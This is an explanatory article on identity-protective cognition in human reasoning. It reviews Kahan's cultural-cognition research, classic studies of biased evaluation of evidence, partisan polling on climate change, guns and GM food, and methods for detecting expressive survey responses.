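# Identity-protective cognition and the effect of perceived group norms on factual beliefs

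## What identity-protective cognition is and where the idea came from

Identity-protective cognition is the proposed tendency to judge evidence on a disputed factual question in a way that keeps one's beliefs in line with those of a valued group, such as a party, a church or a profession. Researchers in psychology, law and political science use the idea to explain why the public still disagrees about issues like climate change and gun violence even when good evidence is easy to find. Psychologists dispute parts of the hypothesis.

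A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty might read the same short report and judge it differently. Say the report compares murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, where only one state in each pair has the death penalty, and in eight pairs that state has the higher murder rate. The opponent thinks this is decent work, while the supporter objects that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. Guess and Coppock (2020) showed invented reports of this kind to online participants and asked them to rate the quality of each study from −8 to 8. Opponents gave reports with evidence against deterrence an average of 2.25, and supporters gave them 0.78. The gap was wider for reports that the death penalty does deter murder, which supporters rated 4.02 on average and opponents rated −0.56.

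These ratings alone do not show that anyone was protecting an identity. The supporter may have read other studies and have honest grounds for doubting this one. Identity-protective cognition adds a claim about the cause: the reader's group tilts the judgment, and the reader does not notice. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, spelled out the reasoning. Belonging to a group brings material benefits, and also status and self-esteem. A member whose beliefs drift away from the group's risks a rift with the others, so people have an unconscious motive to bring their beliefs into line, factual ones included. (One person's view of the climate does nothing to the climate, but it can cost that person friends.)

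*Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) defines the concept more simply, as the tendency to credit and dismiss evidence in patterns that match the beliefs predominant in one's group. Researchers can look for this pattern in data, but a motive is much harder to observe, and a good part of their disagreement is about whether a motive is needed to explain the pattern.

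### Facts, values and other sources of error

The idea applies to disputes of fact, such as whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate. That question has an answer even if the data are too poor to establish it. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the state ought to execute murderers, because that is a question of value. Different values are also enough to explain why a socialist and a libertarian want different tax rates, without a theory of biased reasoning. It is more surprising that people's values predict what they think the murder statistics show or, in two of Kahan's examples, whether they think private gun ownership raises violent crime and whether they think abortion damages women's health.

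Identity-protective cognition is one kind of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a goal other than accuracy. There are many other kinds, and some don't involve a group. For example, a student may remember her successes more readily than her failures because she wants to feel good about her prospects.

Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence that agrees with what one already thinks, is also distinct from identity-protective cognition. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found it when they let people choose whose arguments to read on affirmative action and gun control. They also found what they call disconfirmation bias, in which people argue against unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones without examining them. Both biases start from an opinion the person already holds, whereas identity-protective cognition should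 occur even when the person has no opinion yet, as long as their values favor one side.

Kahan describes an experiment that comes close to this situation. It tested views on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms, when about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Participants who received no information held similar views whatever their values, and by the researchers' statistical estimate about 61% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Other participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks. The estimate rose to 86% among those whose values favoured free markets and established authority, and fell to 23% among those whose values favoured equality and collective provision. Existing opinions about nanotechnology can't easily explain this split, but participants may well have already believed that new technology in general is safe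 or unsafe, and a general belief can have the same effect as a specific one.

Simple ignorance involves no bias. Someone who has never learned how vaccines work can be wrong about them without defending anything, and would presumably change their mind after hearing a good explanation.

### What people think their group thinks

A first-order belief is a person's own view of a question, for example that burning coal warms the planet. A second-order belief is their view of what other people think about it. A group can pressure its members only through their second-order beliefs. A churchgoer who fears falling out with her congregation over climate change is reacting to what she thinks the congregation believes, and she may never have asked. Cohen (2003) points out in *Party Over Policy* that people who do not know where their group stands have to estimate what someone with their values should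 think. These estimates can be wrong. When most of a group makes the same mistake about what most of the group thinks or does, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance.

A perceived norm is a person's idea of what most members of a group believe, do or approve of. Psychologists use the term "descriptive norm" for what people do and "injunctive norm" for what they approve of. The two can differ. In an office where nearly everyone flies to conferences but disapproves of flying, a newcomer would pick up opposite norms from watching her colleagues and from listening to what they praise.

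### Early studies of biased perception

Researchers noticed something like identity-protective cognition decades before it had a name. In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a football game that left Princeton's star with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. Hastorf and Cantril (1954), in *They Saw a Game*, showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students and asked them to mark every infraction they saw. On average, both groups counted a little over four infractions by the Princeton team, but for the Dartmouth team, the Dartmouth students counted 4.3 and the Princeton students 9.8. One Dartmouth alumnus, who could not find the fouls he had heard about in his copy of the film, sent a telegram asking for the missing part. Nothing seems to have been missing, according to Dartmouth's Rauner Library in *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024).

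The study cannot establish that loyalty caused the difference in the students' counts, though that is the obvious explanation. Each campus newspaper had printed its own version of the game, and a student who had read that Dartmouth played dirty would look harder for dirty play, loyal or not. It is also unclear which count was biased. The referees had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, and Hastorf and Cantril declined to judge who was to blame.

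The death-penalty experiment comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates, and gave all of them two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. Each side rated the study that agreed with it as the better one, supporters by 3.1 points and opponents by 1.8. The students also said that reading both studies had moved them further towards the side they started on. The experiment became famous because this result suggested that mixed evidence drives people apart.

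The finding that people rate evidence in a slanted way has held up well, but the finding that mixed evidence drives them further apart mostly has not. When Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people, they got much the same pattern. But everyone in that procedure reads both studies, so there is no comparison group. Guess and Coppock therefore also randomly varied how much evidence on each side people read, and both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they had seen. None of the three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* produced any sign of backlash, meaning movement away from the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarisation occurs only infrequently after people read mixed evidence. People can rate a study lower because they dislike its result and still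 shift a little in its direction.

Psychologists had meanwhile been arguing about whether motives were needed to explain apparently wishful reasoning. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that every such case could equally come from prior beliefs, meaning how probable the person thought the claim was before seeing the new evidence. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder also has good reason to suspect a flaw in a study that finds otherwise.

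Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people's goals affect which memories and rules of inference they call up. People who want to be accurate use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with what Kunda calls a directional goal, a wish to reach a particular conclusion, use the methods most likely to produce it. But they still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Kahan argued in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions.

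### Cultural theory and the two worldview scales

Kunda's account doesn't specify which conclusions people will want to reach. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already proposed an answer for beliefs about danger in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, which set out a cultural theory of risk. They argued that people notice dangers when recognising them would support the way of life they favour, and overlook dangers when recognising them would undermine it. Pollution was their main example. If industry is poisoning the air, the government has grounds to restrict industry, which is unwelcome to people who prize free enterprise. The claim is also unwelcome to people who respect established authority, because it implies that those in charge have been incompetent. People who see commerce as a source of injustice will find it easy to believe.

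Douglas and Wildavsky explained such beliefs by how they benefit a way of life, which leaves unclear how any particular person comes to hold them. Kahan proposes identity-protective cognition as one of the missing mechanisms. In his account, individuals protect their own standing among people like themselves, and this produces the pattern of beliefs across society.

To test the theory, Kahan's group needed to measure ways of life. Earlier questionnaires had a separate scale for each outlook, and quite a few people scored high on contradictory outlooks. Kahan's group instead used two scales, each running between opposites, and asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements.

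The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale concerns whether rank and fixed social roles should decide who gets what. Agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a person towards the hierarchical end, and agreeing that wealth should be more equal moves them towards the egalitarian end. The individualism–communitarianism scale concerns whether people should fend for themselves. Agreeing that "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" counts as individualist, and agreeing that society is responsible for meeting everyone's basic needs counts as communitarian. The two scores place a person on a map whose four corners include hierarchical individualist and egalitarian communitarian.

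Douglas herself complained that the items felt American, and Kahan suspects that they would perform poorly if simply translated for use abroad. Some items also closely resemble the opinions the scales are supposed to explain. For example, one individualist statement describes nearly all government regulation as wasteful. Anyone who agrees with it already has a reason to doubt dangers that would call for regulation, so a correlation between agreement and doubt is not very surprising.

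### The white-male effect

The name "identity-protective cognition" comes from *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007), which applied the scales to a puzzle in survey research. White men report less fear of many dangers, from pollution and handguns to blood transfusions and red meat, than women and minorities do. The gap remains after researchers control for education, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment, so better information does not explain it. Women's role in looking after others does not explain it either, since African American men give answers much like women's. Feeling politically powerless accounts for some of the difference, but much of it remains unexplained.

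Kahan and colleagues suspected that a minority of white men, whose status was especially at risk, produced the whole effect. They reasoned that among people with a hierarchical outlook, men gain status through authority in industry and government, while women gain it mainly through the home. Guns are tied to the male roles of protector and provider. A claim that industry or guns endanger the public would therefore threaten these men's status more than anyone else's.

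The survey of 1,800 Americans supported this. The racial difference in environmental fears remained after controls for income, education and political ideology, but disappeared once the analysis included worldview. A hierarchical outlook was associated with scepticism about environmental risk much more strongly in men than in women. The gender difference also disappeared once the researchers accounted for the extreme scepticism of white hierarchical men. Fears about guns followed a similar pattern. The white men responsible for these differences, who are both hierarchical and individualistic, make up less than a sixth of the population, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a post from Kahan's research group.

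Still, the survey recorded opinions at one moment and did not ask anyone to weigh evidence. White hierarchical men may also know different people and read different things than others do, which could produce the same answers without any wish to protect an identity. *Key Insight* adds a more demanding prediction. If these men are defending their standing, they should not be fearless about every risk, and they should worry about the risks of regulation where regulation itself is the threat. Kahan reported newer survey data that fit this prediction. The data are evidence against the idea that these men are just bolder than everyone else, but they don't settle whether the men are motivated to protect an identity.

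### The science comprehension account

The main rival explanation is what Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, call the science comprehension thesis. According to this thesis, public conflict over risks persists because people lack the knowledge and reasoning ability to make sense of the evidence. The white-male findings are only weak evidence against it. Controlling for education did not remove the gaps, but years of schooling are a rough measure of whether someone can follow a scientific argument.

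The two accounts make different predictions about what would happen if people understood science better. If poor comprehension causes the disagreement, people who reason well with numbers should converge on what the evidence supports, whichever group they belong to. If people are protecting their standing in a group, greater skill need not lead them to agree, and it could increase disagreement by making them better at finding fault with unwelcome results. Kahan, Peters and their colleagues tested these predictions in an experiment with number problems.

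## How far beliefs about climate, guns and GM food follow group identity

Identity-protective cognition can only help to explain disagreements that run along group lines. Americans divide sharply by party over climate change and guns, but surveys have found no party difference over genetically modified (GM) food. Pollsters usually record party rather than scores on Kahan's worldview scales, and party is only one of the groups a person might care about.

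### Climate change

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 75% said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, the view of almost all climate scientists. Only 21% of Republicans and Republican leaners agreed. The gap was 54 points, and Pew has found one of at least 46 points in every survey since 2016.

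Republicans did not settle on one alternative. Some 37% chose natural patterns, and most of the rest either saw no solid evidence of warming or were unsure. Age made a large difference too. About four in ten Republicans under 30 said that humans are the main cause, against 8% of those aged 65 and over. But even the younger Republicans were far less likely to say so than Democrats of any age. (More education went with more acceptance among Democrats but not among Republicans.)

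Gallup surveyed Americans in the same month and got higher numbers from both parties. In *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 90% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 28% of Republicans attributed rising temperatures to pollution from human activities. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Gallup asked people to choose between human pollution and natural changes, while Pew also let them answer that there is no solid evidence or that they weren't sure. Gallup also counted independents separately, so the partisans in its two party groups are more committed.

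Gallup has asked about the cause of global warming since 2001, when 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human pollution. The gap has since grown from 20 points to 62, as the share rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Something about the issue or the parties must have changed, because a fixed difference in how liberals and conservatives think can't explain a change this large in 25 years. Some of the growth may come from people switching parties, because a climate sceptic who leaves the Democrats widens the gap without changing their mind.

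The gap also depends on which climate question people answer. *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?*, from the National Center for Science Education, describes a poll in which 89% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said that climate change is happening. Most people in both parties agreed, and the gap was 30 points. When Gallup asked whether the effects of global warming have already begun, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said yes.

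### Guns

The University of Maryland and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,203 adults in spring 2023 what would happen to crime if more Americans owned guns. According to Maryland Today's *UMD Critical Issues Poll*, 68% of Democrats expected more crime, while 49% of Republicans expected less and 42% expected no effect. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Democrats expected more crime and 56% of Republicans expected less. Both parties had moved away from the idea that guns reduce crime, Democrats more than Republicans.

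In a more recent poll, YouGov (2024) found that 74% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 16% of Republicans thought stricter gun laws would reduce the number of mass shootings. The Maryland researchers had asked about stricter requirements for legally obtaining a gun, and 34% of Republicans thought these would help. The two polls differed in method as well as wording, but the contrast suggests that no single percentage can be treated as the Republican view.

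Within days of a school shooting in Minneapolis in August 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,690 adults whether stricter gun laws could have prevented it. Among Democrats, 74% said yes, while among Republicans 21% said yes and 71% said no. Only 15% of the whole sample were unsure, though just 34% had read or heard a lot about the shooting and 15% had heard nothing. Many people must have been answering from their general view of gun laws. They would do this if they were protecting an identity, but also if they were applying a prior belief to a case they knew little about.

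In the same survey, support for stricter gun laws differed from beliefs about what such laws achieve. About 35% of Republicans wanted stricter laws on handgun sales, but only 21% thought stricter laws could have prevented the shooting. People can doubt that a law would have prevented a particular shooting and still want it for other reasons.

Democrats and Republicans also agree about some of the causes of gun violence. In the Minneapolis survey, 69% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that mental illness had played a role, but 76% of Democrats and only 14% of Republicans said the same of "too many guns". Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in 2017. More than eight in ten people in each party thought that easy illegal access to guns contributed at least a fair amount to gun violence, but 76% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought the same of easy legal access. The parties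 differ most over causes that would justify restricting lawful ownership, which fits Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk.

But Republicans and Democrats also have different experiences of guns. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 40% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats owned a gun. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 71% of gun owners thought gun ownership does more to increase safety than to reduce it, compared with 37% of non-owners. It also found that 65% of rural residents thought gun ownership increases safety, while 64% of urban residents thought it reduces safety. A farmer and a city resident could both be generalising honestly from what they see around them, and polls that compare parties can't separate the effect of such experience from that of party loyalty.

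### GM food

In 2015 Pew Research Center reported no statistically significant difference between the parties, or between liberals and conservatives, on whether GM foods are safe to eat. In an older YouGov survey, 39% of both Democrats and Republicans thought GM ingredients should not be allowed in food. The only sizeable difference was between women, 46% of whom supported a ban, and men, 34% of whom did.

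Public acceptance of the science does not explain why the parties agree about GM foods. A 2016 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine suggests a scientific consensus that GM foods are safe. Yet in an October 2019 Pew survey, described in Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020), 51% of adults thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods, 41% thought they made no difference and 7% thought they were better. Evidently, many people can disagree with scientists without encouragement from a party.

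| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is mostly due to human activity (Pew Research Center, 2026) | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural changes (Gallup, 2026) | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Climate change is happening (NCSE) | 89% | 59% | 30 |
| Stricter gun laws would reduce mass shootings (YouGov, 2024) | 74% | 16% | 58 |
| Stricter gun laws could have prevented the Minneapolis shooting (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025) | 74% | 21% | 53 |
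| GM ingredients should not be allowed in food (YouGov) | 39% | 39% | 0 |

Knowledge of science predicts views of GM food better than party does. Pew Research Center found that 48% of people who knew more about science thought GM foods safe and 47% thought them unsafe. Among those who knew less, 26% thought them safe and 66% unsafe. The difference is in the direction the science comprehension account predicts, although the better informed were still evenly split.

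Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that people strongly opposed to genetic modification rated their own knowledge highly but knew little, according to the summary in *Perceived subjective versus objective knowledge*. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* offers some support. About 21% of the participants who were most confident in their knowledge were extremely negative about genetic modification, compared with 10–14% of less confident participants. Still, nearly four in five of the most confident participants were not extremely negative, so confidence is a weak guide to a person's view.

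*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports a probability survey of UK adults about genetics in general and particular technologies. People with strongly positive or strongly negative attitudes were more confident than others that they understood the science, but only the most positive actually understood it better. Confidence therefore seems to go with strong opinions in either direction, but strong opponents, unlike strong supporters, know less than they think.

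Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found a possible reason. Consumers who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk and less benefit in GM food. They were also more educated and had been exposed to more negative information about it. Someone who has read many alarming articles might reasonably feel well informed. These studies are correlational, though, so opponents might equally have become confident after they came to oppose GM food. The studies also did not test whether opponents were protecting their standing in some group other than a political party, such as a circle of friends who buy organic food.

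A political identity may now be forming around food. Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) is a movement promoted by the Trump administration and led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In a poll described by Reason (2026), about a third of respondents identified with MAHA, and 49% of those called banning GM foods a key priority of the movement. About two-thirds of supporters are Republican, according to CIDRAP's *KFF poll shows 41% of US adults back MAHA agenda*. Pew's comparison of the parties predates MAHA, and a partisan gap on GM food could open as it did on climate change.

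Views on food additives may not follow group identity closely. In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 75% of adults said there was too little regulation of chemical additives in food, while 41% supported the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement. Only half of the people who identified with MAHA said they could explain what it is. Voters were also fairly evenly divided over whom they trusted on additives and pesticides, with 31% naming the Democrats, 27% the Republicans and 31% neither.

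### Other countries

People on the political right are more sceptical about climate change in many countries, but the link is usually weaker than in the United States. Welsch (2022), in *What shapes cognitions of climate change in Europe?*, describes a comparison of 25 countries by Hornsey and colleagues, who measured ideology in five ways. The links between ideology and climate scepticism were stronger in the United States than in the other 24 countries taken together. People further to the right were more sceptical in 19 of the 25 countries, but the relationship was statistically significant in only seven.

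Welsch's analysis used about 30,000 responses from 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey. People placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and answered questions about whether the climate is changing, what causes it and how bad the effects will be. People further to the right tended to accept climate change slightly less, with correlations from −0.098 to −0.127 across the questions, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Squared, these correlations mean that left–right position accounts for 1% to 1.6% of the variation in answers.

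Welsch also estimated the effect of ideology after allowing for moral values, education, income and other characteristics. For someone without a degree, each step to the right lowered belief in a human cause by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Moving from far left to far right would lower it by about 0.3 points, less than half the standard deviation among respondents. Some moral values, such as support for equal opportunities, correlated with climate beliefs about as strongly as ideology did.

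These figures may understate the divide in some places. Welsch excluded people who said climate change isn't happening, the most sceptical group, from the question about its cause. The 23 countries include Sweden, Israel and Russia, where "left" and "right" may not mean the same thing, and pooling all the countries could hide a strong relationship in one of them. A correlation with ideology also can't be compared directly with a gap between two parties. Hornsey and colleagues' comparison is more informative here because they applied the same measures to the United States and the other countries.

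COVID-19 allowed another comparison, because conservatives in different countries faced the same virus. For *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in March and December 2020 about risks, precautions and 21 false claims then in circulation. Opinion was more polarised in the United States than in Canada or the United Kingdom. American conservatives saw less risk than liberals, believed more of the false claims and were more hesitant about vaccination.

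The differences between the three countries suggest that conservatism alone did not make people doubt the danger. Pennycook and colleagues point to political leadership as a possible reason for these differences. President Trump often contradicted his own experts, while Prime Minister Boris Johnson mostly deferred to his. People who trusted conservative American news outlets and distrusted liberal ones were also much more sceptical about the virus, so the researchers suggest that differences in information may drive the polarisation. This is an alternative explanation to identity protection, as it was for the white-male effect. But identity might also influence which outlets people trust, and the surveys can't show whether it does. The samples were not nationally representative, but they all came from the same online panel, which makes the comparison between countries fairer.

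### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

All of these comparisons depend on people believing the answers they give. Some people may instead give a survey answer they don't believe to show support for their side, which researchers call expressive responding. A Republican who privately accepts that humans are warming the planet might deny it to annoy a pollster, and a Democrat might blame guns for a shooting without having thought about it, because that is their side's answer. If expressive responding is common, the gaps in the polls exaggerate how much people's beliefs differ.

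Answers to other survey questions can offer clues about whether people believe what they say. American conservatives who said they saw little risk in COVID-19 also reported taking fewer precautions, which suggests that they believed what they said about the risk. But the precautions were self-reported too, so some people may have given both answers to show support for their side.

A more direct approach is to give people a financial reason to answer sincerely. Bullock and colleagues (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), and Rathje and colleagues (2023) ran experiments that paid people for correct answers. In the basic design, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and ask both the same factual questions. One group gets a flat fee, while the other also earns money for each correct answer. Because people are assigned at random, a difference between the groups in the size of the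 partisan gap should be due to the payment.

In an invented example, 75% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in the flat-fee group correctly answer a question that embarrasses Republicans. In the bonus group, the figures are 75% and 50%, so the bonus has halved the gap from 50 points to 25. One natural interpretation is that a quarter of the Republicans knew the answer all along and had answered wrongly to support their side.

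That conclusion could be wrong in either direction. A dollar may be too little to outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's party, in which case some of the remaining gap is also insincere. But money also gives people a reason to think harder. A Republican who answered carelessly for the flat fee, then remembered a relevant news story when offered a bonus, was sincere both times. In Kunda's terms, the payment strengthened the goal of being accurate rather than exposing a lie.

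Guesses can also be mistaken for beliefs, because people who don't know the answer often pick the one that favors their party. Researchers can account for this by paying for correct answers and paying a smaller amount for "don't know". If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 30 cents, someone who only wants the money should choose an answer only when they are more than 30% sure of it. Any partisan gap among the remaining answers is then more likely to reflect real confidence.

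The most awkward problem with payment is that it rewards people for matching the researcher's answer key. A sceptic who sincerely believes that warming is natural, but assumes that a university researcher will count "human activity" as correct, has good reason to give that answer for the money. The gap would narrow, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the sceptic's unpaid answer was insincere. Researchers could check for this by asking some participants which answer they expect to be marked correct. The problem should be smaller for questions with an official figure that both sides accept, such as the unemployment rate. A fair key is hard to write for a question as broad as whether gun laws reduce crime, because the answer may depend on the law.

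Another test for expressive responding uses a question that people can answer just by looking. If one of two photographs plainly shows a bigger crowd, poor information can't explain why someone picks the other. Schaffner and Luks ran this test in 2018 with photographs of an inauguration crowd, and Ross and Levy replicated it in 2023. The test still needs a comparison with people who have no stake in the answer, because some participants in any survey click at random. A wrong answer may also be sincere, as the Princeton–Dartmouth film study suggests, although comparing two crowds leaves less room for interpretation than judging a tackle. A photograph can only test beliefs that people can check at a glance, and someone who would lie about a crowd to support a politician may still be sincere about the climate.

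People may also sincerely answer a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. Kahan reported in 2015 that people answer differently when asked what climate scientists believe than when asked what is true. A belief about what scientists believe is a second-order belief, and a person can know what scientists have concluded and still reject it. A pollster who asks only about the cause of warming therefore can't tell whether someone who answers wrongly doesn't know the science or doesn't accept it.

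*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that in April 2026, 59% of Americans thought global warming was mostly human-caused and 27% thought it was mostly natural. Asked what most scientists think, Americans were more than twice as likely to answer correctly as incorrectly. On GM food, by contrast, Pew Research Center found in 2016 that a majority of Americans thought scientists disagreed about its safety, so many people who doubt that it is safe may not know that they disagree with experts.

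This distinction also affects how to interpret the payment experiments. A Republican who answers "human activity" for a dollar may be reporting what climate scientists think, and may have been just as honest when telling Pew that the cause was natural.

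## Why a factual belief would be worth protecting

Kahan's explanation of identity-protective cognition starts from how little one person's opinion affects public issues. Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio decides that global warming is natural. Her driving, her vote and her arguments over dinner have too little influence to change how fast the planet warms or which laws Congress passes. But if all her friends blame humans for the warming, her new opinion could change how they treat her.

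Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about the science, but can lose her peers' trust, her good name in the community and even economic opportunities by being out of step with a close-knit group. She is therefore better off reading evidence in whatever way keeps her beliefs in line with the group's, whether or not those beliefs are true.

Kahan calls this expressive rationality. "Rational" here means only that a way of thinking serves the person's own ends, and "expressive" refers to what a belief tells other people about whoever holds it. In his post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he suggests that the wrong view of climate change could make someone look untrustworthy or stupid to her own side. (Philosophers disagree about whether believing something on these terms deserves to be called rational.)

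### A tragedy of the commons

Reading evidence to fit one's group can suit each person and still be bad for everyone. Voters need a roughly accurate picture of climate change to choose a sensible policy, and if each camp reads the evidence to suit itself, they will get that picture late or not at all. Kahan and his colleagues call this the "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the standard example of a shared pasture. Each herder gains by adding a cow and bears only a small share of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. A herder who holds back gives up a cow and saves almost no grass. In the same way, a person who starts to judge climate evidence purely on its merits bears all the social consequences herself, while public policy stays as it was.

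The comparison to herders overgrazing a shared pasture is imperfect. Every herder damages the pasture, but someone whose group happens to be right about the science does little harm by agreeing with it. Herders can also see the grass disappearing, while people who unconsciously slant evidence think they are being fair.

A government can't do much about how people weigh evidence, so Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue in *A Tale of Two Vaccines* for protecting the "science communication environment", the circle of trusted people from whom most of us learn what experts know. They regard it as a public good, like clean air, which individuals acting separately won't protect.

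### The argument in numbers

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, states the hypothesis with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after seeing new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean three chances that it is true for every one that it is false, a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A person's prior odds are her odds before she sees the evidence, and her posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by comparing how probable it is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

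Suppose Ann and Beth both think there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that banning concealed handguns reduces crime. They then read a study whose results are three times as probable if the ban works as if it doesn't, so the true likelihood ratio is 3. Ann's friends don't care about guns. She applies the ratio of 3, gets posterior odds of 3 to 1 and is now 75% confident that the ban works. Beth's friends all oppose the ban. She judges the study worthless, which amounts to applying a ratio of 1, so she stays at 50%.

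Beth has not violated Bayes' theorem, which, as Kahan points out, covers how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. Ann based her ratio on the quality of the study, while Beth, without realising it, based hers on how accepting the study would affect her place among her friends. Beth had no prior leaning, so she also differs from someone with confirmation bias, who would base the ratio on a prior belief. Real people usually do have a prior leaning, and two people with different priors can disagree widely even if both apply the correct ratio, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

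The gap between Ann and Beth widens as evidence accumulates. After five independent studies of the same strength, Ann's odds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, or more than 99%, while Beth is still at 50%. But Beth's ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case. Guess and Coppock's participants moved towards evidence they disliked, so a more realistic Beth might apply a ratio of 1.5. She would reach 60% after one study and 88% after five. Discounting evidence by this much delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. For the disagreement to last for decades, Beth would probably also need to keep finding studies that point the other way and give them too much weight.

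### Evidence that dissent is costly

Kahan argues in his essays that dissent carries a social penalty, but he doesn't measure it. Some direct evidence comes from Twitter, where Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, tracked interactions between 51,537 pairs of users over two periods. They found that people who didn't join other members of their group in sharing fake news were penalized socially. The tracking was unobtrusive, so users had no reason to behave differently for the researchers.

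These data are a limited test of Kahan's premise. Someone who stops sharing what the group shares may already be losing interest in the group, so the relationships might have faded anyway. Losing touch with people on Twitter is also much less serious than losing a job or a close friend.

A bigger difficulty is that Twitter users can see what someone shares but not what she believes. According to PsyPost (2023), Lawson and his colleagues left open whether social pressure makes people believe false news or only makes them pass it on. A dissenter who keeps quiet, or pretends to agree, could avoid the social penalty without changing her mind. So Kahan needs to explain why sincere belief would benefit her more than pretence.

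*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) offers an explanation of why a factual belief would be worth protecting. A belief reliably disposes a person to act in ways that show which group she belongs to, and the people around her judge her character by those acts. If she really believes what her friends believe, she never has to remember to pretend. This seems plausible for someone who talks about politics every week, but less so for someone whose friends hardly ever mention the climate, because she could easily hide her view.

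Many people also disagree openly with their party, at least to pollsters. For example, many younger Republicans blame humans for global warming. The social penalty for dissent presumably depends on a person's friends, colleagues and relatives, and party membership is a poor guide to who those people are.

### When mistakes are expensive

Kahan's other premise, that a factual mistake does not harm the person who makes it, fits climate change well but fits some of his other topics badly. A person deciding whether to keep a gun at home has good reason to want to know whether it would make the household safer. During the pandemic, anyone who wrongly dismissed the danger of COVID-19 could fall ill as a result.

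Kahan accepts that the same person is a citizen in one setting and a parent, professional or investor in another, and that wrong beliefs can harm them in these other roles. He suggests that people may switch to a more accurate way of thinking when they take on those roles. If so, the group's influence should weaken as the personal consequences of error become more serious.

Some experiments pay participants for correct answers, so that a wrong answer loses them money. Kahan rates one by Khanna and Sood as the strongest. They paid some participants for correctly interpreting data about gun control, and the payment reduced politically biased answers among people who were good with numbers. This is the expected result if people trade accuracy against standing in a group. Kahan is cautious about it because the participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small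 tasks for very low pay, and such workers may be unusually willing to guess which answer the researcher wants.

Kahan also rejects the inference that unpaid partisan answers are insincere. Nobody pays citizens for being right about the climate, so he considers the paid answers artificial. This is a fair point about everyday life, but it makes his account harder to test with money, because he can explain either result. He can say that people switched roles if payment removes a bias, or that the motive was strong if the bias survives.

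### How an unconscious process could follow the costs

In the Cultural Cognition Project post, Kahan claims only that people tend to settle into ways of thinking that serve their ends, including unconscious ones. They don't deliberately compare the harm of being wrong with the harm of dissenting, and he doubts that they could, because deciding to believe something on the grounds that it is useful is barely coherent. Most people would need no special skill to arrive at their group's position, since going along with friends and picking up on what admired figures say would usually be enough.

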